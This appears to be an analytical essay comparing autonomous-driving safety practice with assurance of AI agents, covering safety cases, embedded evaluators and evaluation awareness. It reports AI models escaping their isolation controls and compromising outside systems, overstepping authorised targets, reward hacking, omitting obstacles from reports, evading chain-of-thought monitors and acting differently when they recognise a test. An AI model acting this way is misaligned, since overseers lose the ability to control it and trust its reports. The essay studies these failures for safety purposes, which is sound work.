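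Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. This fits Microsoft's broader aim of building subordinate and controllable AI, as described in Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*.

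Strict ranking suits shutdown better than collisions, because an agent can work normally and still stop when told to, whereas a car cannot drive without some risk of collision. The rule about workarounds is less clear. If the cache agent had permission to delete files and no instruction about other teams, it arguably broke no rule. The developer would need a more specific rule, such as one that allows deleting a file only if its owner agrees or nobody has opened it for 30 days. So far the code only describes a trade-off in writing, since Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans a revision to guide development from 2027.

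### Domains and two-sided tests

A claim about an agent needs an operational design domain as much as a claim about a planner does. For the cache agent, the domain would list the tools, accounts and files it can reach, how long it may run, and who is available to answer its questions. It should also describe the software around the model. OpenAI explains in its advice on third-party evaluations that an agent's performance depends on its environment and setup as well as on the model.

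An agent is harder to keep inside its domain than a car is. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, bypassed the controls isolating them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target. Stating a capable agent's domain is therefore of little use without evidence that the agent can't leave it. That evidence has to come from serious attempts to break out, since an agent that stays inside during routine work may have had no reason to leave.

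Two-sided testing, which checks for both overstepping and excessive caution, transfers well to other goal-directed AI. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but a model that gave up on every hard task would also score 0%. OpenAI does measure both sides for harmful requests, and reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones.

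A tester could do the same with the cache by varying how recently someone used a file and how urgently the user wants the space freed. The agent should delete a file that its owner has marked as obsolete, and ask about one that another team opened an hour ago. If it deletes recently used files only when the user mentions a deadline, it is behaving like the planner that accepted shorter gaps after long waits.

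The size of a test also limits what it can show. Gray Swan's test of reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit through a shortcut or by crossing a boundary, has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's November 2026 model, reward-hacked in 0.8% of scenarios, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The test clearly separates the two models, but it can't support a strong claim about how rarely Astra does it. If there were 250 runs, for example, 0.8% would be two failures, and the true rate could plausibly be nearly 3%.

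### Action checks, staged release and incident reports

A runtime check for an agent would examine each proposed action, such as a deletion or a payment, before it takes effect. While using a long-running model internally, OpenAI found that each step could look acceptable even when the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved, and that a model could learn what the approval system missed and work around it. The company paused internal use of the model and added monitoring of whole sequences. A runtime check on a car passing the van also has to consider the whole pass, but the pass lasts four seconds, while an agent may work for hours or days.

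Stopping an agent also differs from stopping a car. OpenAI halts a flagged process if its staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A car at 10 m/s would travel 18 kilometres in that time. Halting an agent is usually safe because, unlike a car, it has no traffic behind it, though halting one halfway through moving a database could leave the database unusable. The 30-minute delay is more worrying, because an agent could delete many files in that time. Holding irreversible actions until someone approves them, while letting the rest continue, would be closer to driving practice.

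Staged release needs more adaptation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research in isolated environments, internal deployment and external deployment. These stages resemble the move from a test driver to driverless service, but the early ones are not necessarily the safest. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal deployment, when a misaligned model might try to corrupt its successor. The Hugging Face incident also began in internal testing. A developer therefore needs a safety argument before its own staff use the model. Restricting what an agent can reach is still a good way to stage its release, much as California took Waymo off freeways but left it on city streets.

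Incident reporting could in principle work for other goal-directed AI. OpenAI already builds tests from its own incidents, as driving developers do from takeovers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company manages catastrophic risks under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. A framework for catastrophic risks will probably miss small failures like the cache deletion, even though small failures have been among the most useful data in driving.

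Someone also has to detect the incident. A crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report, whereas the cache agent left no report. GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model, Sol, were both more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, according to the highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) as reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Developers should therefore look for incidents in logs that the agent cannot edit, and count tasks as well as failures so they can calculate a failure rate.

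### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces how developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, borrowed the safety case from safety engineering. Early papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues justified the method by its use in established safety-critical industries. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

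One published example is the Institute's template for a "cyber inability" argument, which aims to show that a model can't cause serious harm through hacking. Feakins and colleagues object that the template supports its claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence but no argument. This is the template's weakest step, because even if a model fails a set of hacking tasks, the developer still has to argue that the tasks cover what an attacker would need, that the testers gave the model suitable tools, and that the model did not underperform on purpose. Doubt about any of these points is a possible defeater, and readers can't challenge the argument unless the developer writes it down.

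Inability arguments also stop working once a system becomes capable enough. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so it can't argue that they lack dangerous abilities. It has to argue that they are safe because of its safeguards and how the models will behave. Developers of autonomous cars have always been in this position, since any car can hit someone.

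Feakins and colleagues also criticise frontier safety cases for concentrating on the decision to release a finished model. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that tests are only part of the safety argument. The criticism is fair, but training decisions are harder to use as evidence than engine designs. For example, three driving teams trained planners on the same score and got different mixtures of progress and safety.

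More recent work does begin with training. OpenAI thinks developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research is assessing four claims at OpenAI about subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the claims in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares them with the worked argument for the van.

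| Claim about OpenAI's models | Closest claim about the planner |
|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | The training signal does not favour forbidden passes |
| Strong tests do not elicit subversion | The planner waits in tests when it should |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Monitoring would reveal forbidden passes in service |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | The runtime check stops forbidden passes |

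The match is close, but the four claims do not include one that the specification is right or one that the model still does useful work. The fourth claim also has an obvious defeater. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Monitoring actions may be more reliable. Forkast reports that GPT-6 Astra was easier to monitor from its actions alone than GPT-5.6 Sol had been, although its reasoning was more opaque. The research on driving explanations also supports checking actions, since a planner's stated reasons may have little influence on its path.

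The GPT-6 Astra system card handles defeaters better than many driving documents. In it, OpenAI warned that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and told readers to weigh that absence against remaining failures, evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

### Outside assessors

Until recently, outside assessors worked mostly with what a company chose to send them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used internal documents, written answers and staff interviews to review Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whole companies instead of single models, but METR needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public information. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's (2026) published summary of its tests on GPT-5.6 Sol.

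The arrangements from autumn 2026 go further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff had employee-like access, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, which can still remove important evidence. In METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster.

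OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the company's pilot much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their terms vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

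Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access starting in early December, including access to raw chains of thought and at least one internal-only model. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access. It takes no payment and can publish which access requests OpenAI declined. It cannot publish results on internal-only models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

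Assessors who can examine a model's training records and intermediate versions have better evidence than a vehicle authority that receives only a finished safety case. However, a European authority can refuse to approve a car, while these assessors have no equivalent power to stop a release, and OpenAI decides whether to give them further access. Driving authorities could usefully require similar access to training records and intermediate versions, and AI regulators could adopt the power to refuse approval.

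### What does not transfer

Driving has a bounded action space because physics limits what a car can do in the next few seconds. A planner such as ZTRS can therefore score a fixed list of paths and cover most of its useful choices. But an AI agent can write any program, so testers cannot list its options this way or check each one against a simple safe-distance formula.

Driving also has a human benchmark, because millions of people drive and police and insurers record many of their crashes. In the cache example, a careful administrator is a reasonable guide, since most would find out who owned the file before deleting it. But nobody has good figures for how often administrators delete the wrong file, and no administrator works as thousands of copies at once. For ordinary office tasks, assessors can therefore still judge an AI system by what a careful person would do, but they mostly can't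 judge it by comparing its error rate with people's.

Small failures are common in both driving and AI agents, but they may be less useful for predicting serious failures in agents. A near miss and a head-on collision can differ by half a second, so near misses help predict collisions. It is less clear that an agent that deletes a colleague's file is more likely to try to corrupt its successor's training. The rule of three is also little help with a failure that must never happen.

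Finally, the harm from a crash is mostly local. Waymo's cars share software, so they can repeat a mistake across a city, but each car endangers the people near it, and the company can take the fleet off the road. An agent with network access can harm people who have nothing to do with its task, as Hugging Face found, and stolen data or copied software may keep causing harm after the developer shuts the agent down.

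### Evaluation awareness

A model has evaluation awareness if it can recognise that it is in a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that the model may say so in its output or reasoning, or the recognition may be visible only in its internal activity. Evaluation invariance is the extent to which the model's behaviour stays the same whether or not it recognises a test. In October 2025, Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests.

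OpenAI's November system card says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of the earlier model's samples at high reasoning effort. Because GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading some monitors of its reasoning, testers who look for evaluation awareness in the chain of thought may miss some of it.

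Awareness of a test makes the results misleading only if it changes behaviour. Many learner drivers, for example, drive just as carefully after their driving test as during it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that added one line to a task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's November model, took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%.

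This is a counterfactual test like repainting the van, because the extra line should make no difference to a model that stays within its limits. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one artificial environment. The 34% may also be too low for behaviour outside tests, because the model may sometimes have recognised the test without the line.

When Anthropic audited a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it found that the model's recognition of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. The objection is a good one because a reader who knows only the 43% figure cannot tell how far to discount the audit's other results.

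Scenario tests can greatly overstate an agent's safety if the agent can tell when it is being tested. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 95% of tests and always complies in those. In 3,000 test runs, the developer would expect one or two failures instead of 30, and would conclude that the agent was about 20 times safer than it is. If the agent recognised every test, even a million runs would show no failures. The usual statistics assume that test runs resemble real use, and when they don't, running more tests doesn't correct the error.

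Driving practice has methods for dealing with unrealistic tests, but they were not designed for a model that can recognise when it is being tested. Waymo's track tests can expose an unrealistic simulator, but comparing the two would not reveal a problem if the model recognised both as tests and behaved well in both. Surprise tests by an authority would help only if the model could not distinguish them from ordinary work. Testers can make scenarios more realistic, replay real tasks and examine the model's internal activity, but records from actual use become much more important, even though developers cannot wait for them in the case of the most dangerous failures.

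### Whether behavioural evidence is enough

Driving supports the view that people can assure a system without reading its goals. Waymo's learned planner has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and nobody had to find an explicit goal inside the network to establish that. Developers can specify the behaviour they want, test for it, restrict the system and monitor what it does. Supporters can add that researchers cannot yet reliably read a frontier model's goals either, so requiring this before any deployment would rule out many useful agents whose mistakes are easy to correct.

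The opposing view is that these methods work in driving only because most failures are survivable and countable. For example, people could see and count Waymo's school bus violations, and none of those linked to the original fault ended in a collision. If a model corrupted its successor's training, there might be no visible violations to count, and the first failure could be irreversible.

The second view is right about the limits of driving practice, but developers can often bring an agent within those limits. With nightly backups, a cap on deletions and a log that the agent cannot edit, developers can recover from mistakes in the cache and count them, and two-sided tests followed by monitored release should work well. Backups would not undo a break-in at another company. For that kind of failure, the developer needs containment that holds even if the model tries to escape, and evidence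 from inside the model that does not depend on it behaving the same way in tests as in deployment. Until this evidence improves, the safest option is to withhold the access that would make such a failure possible.
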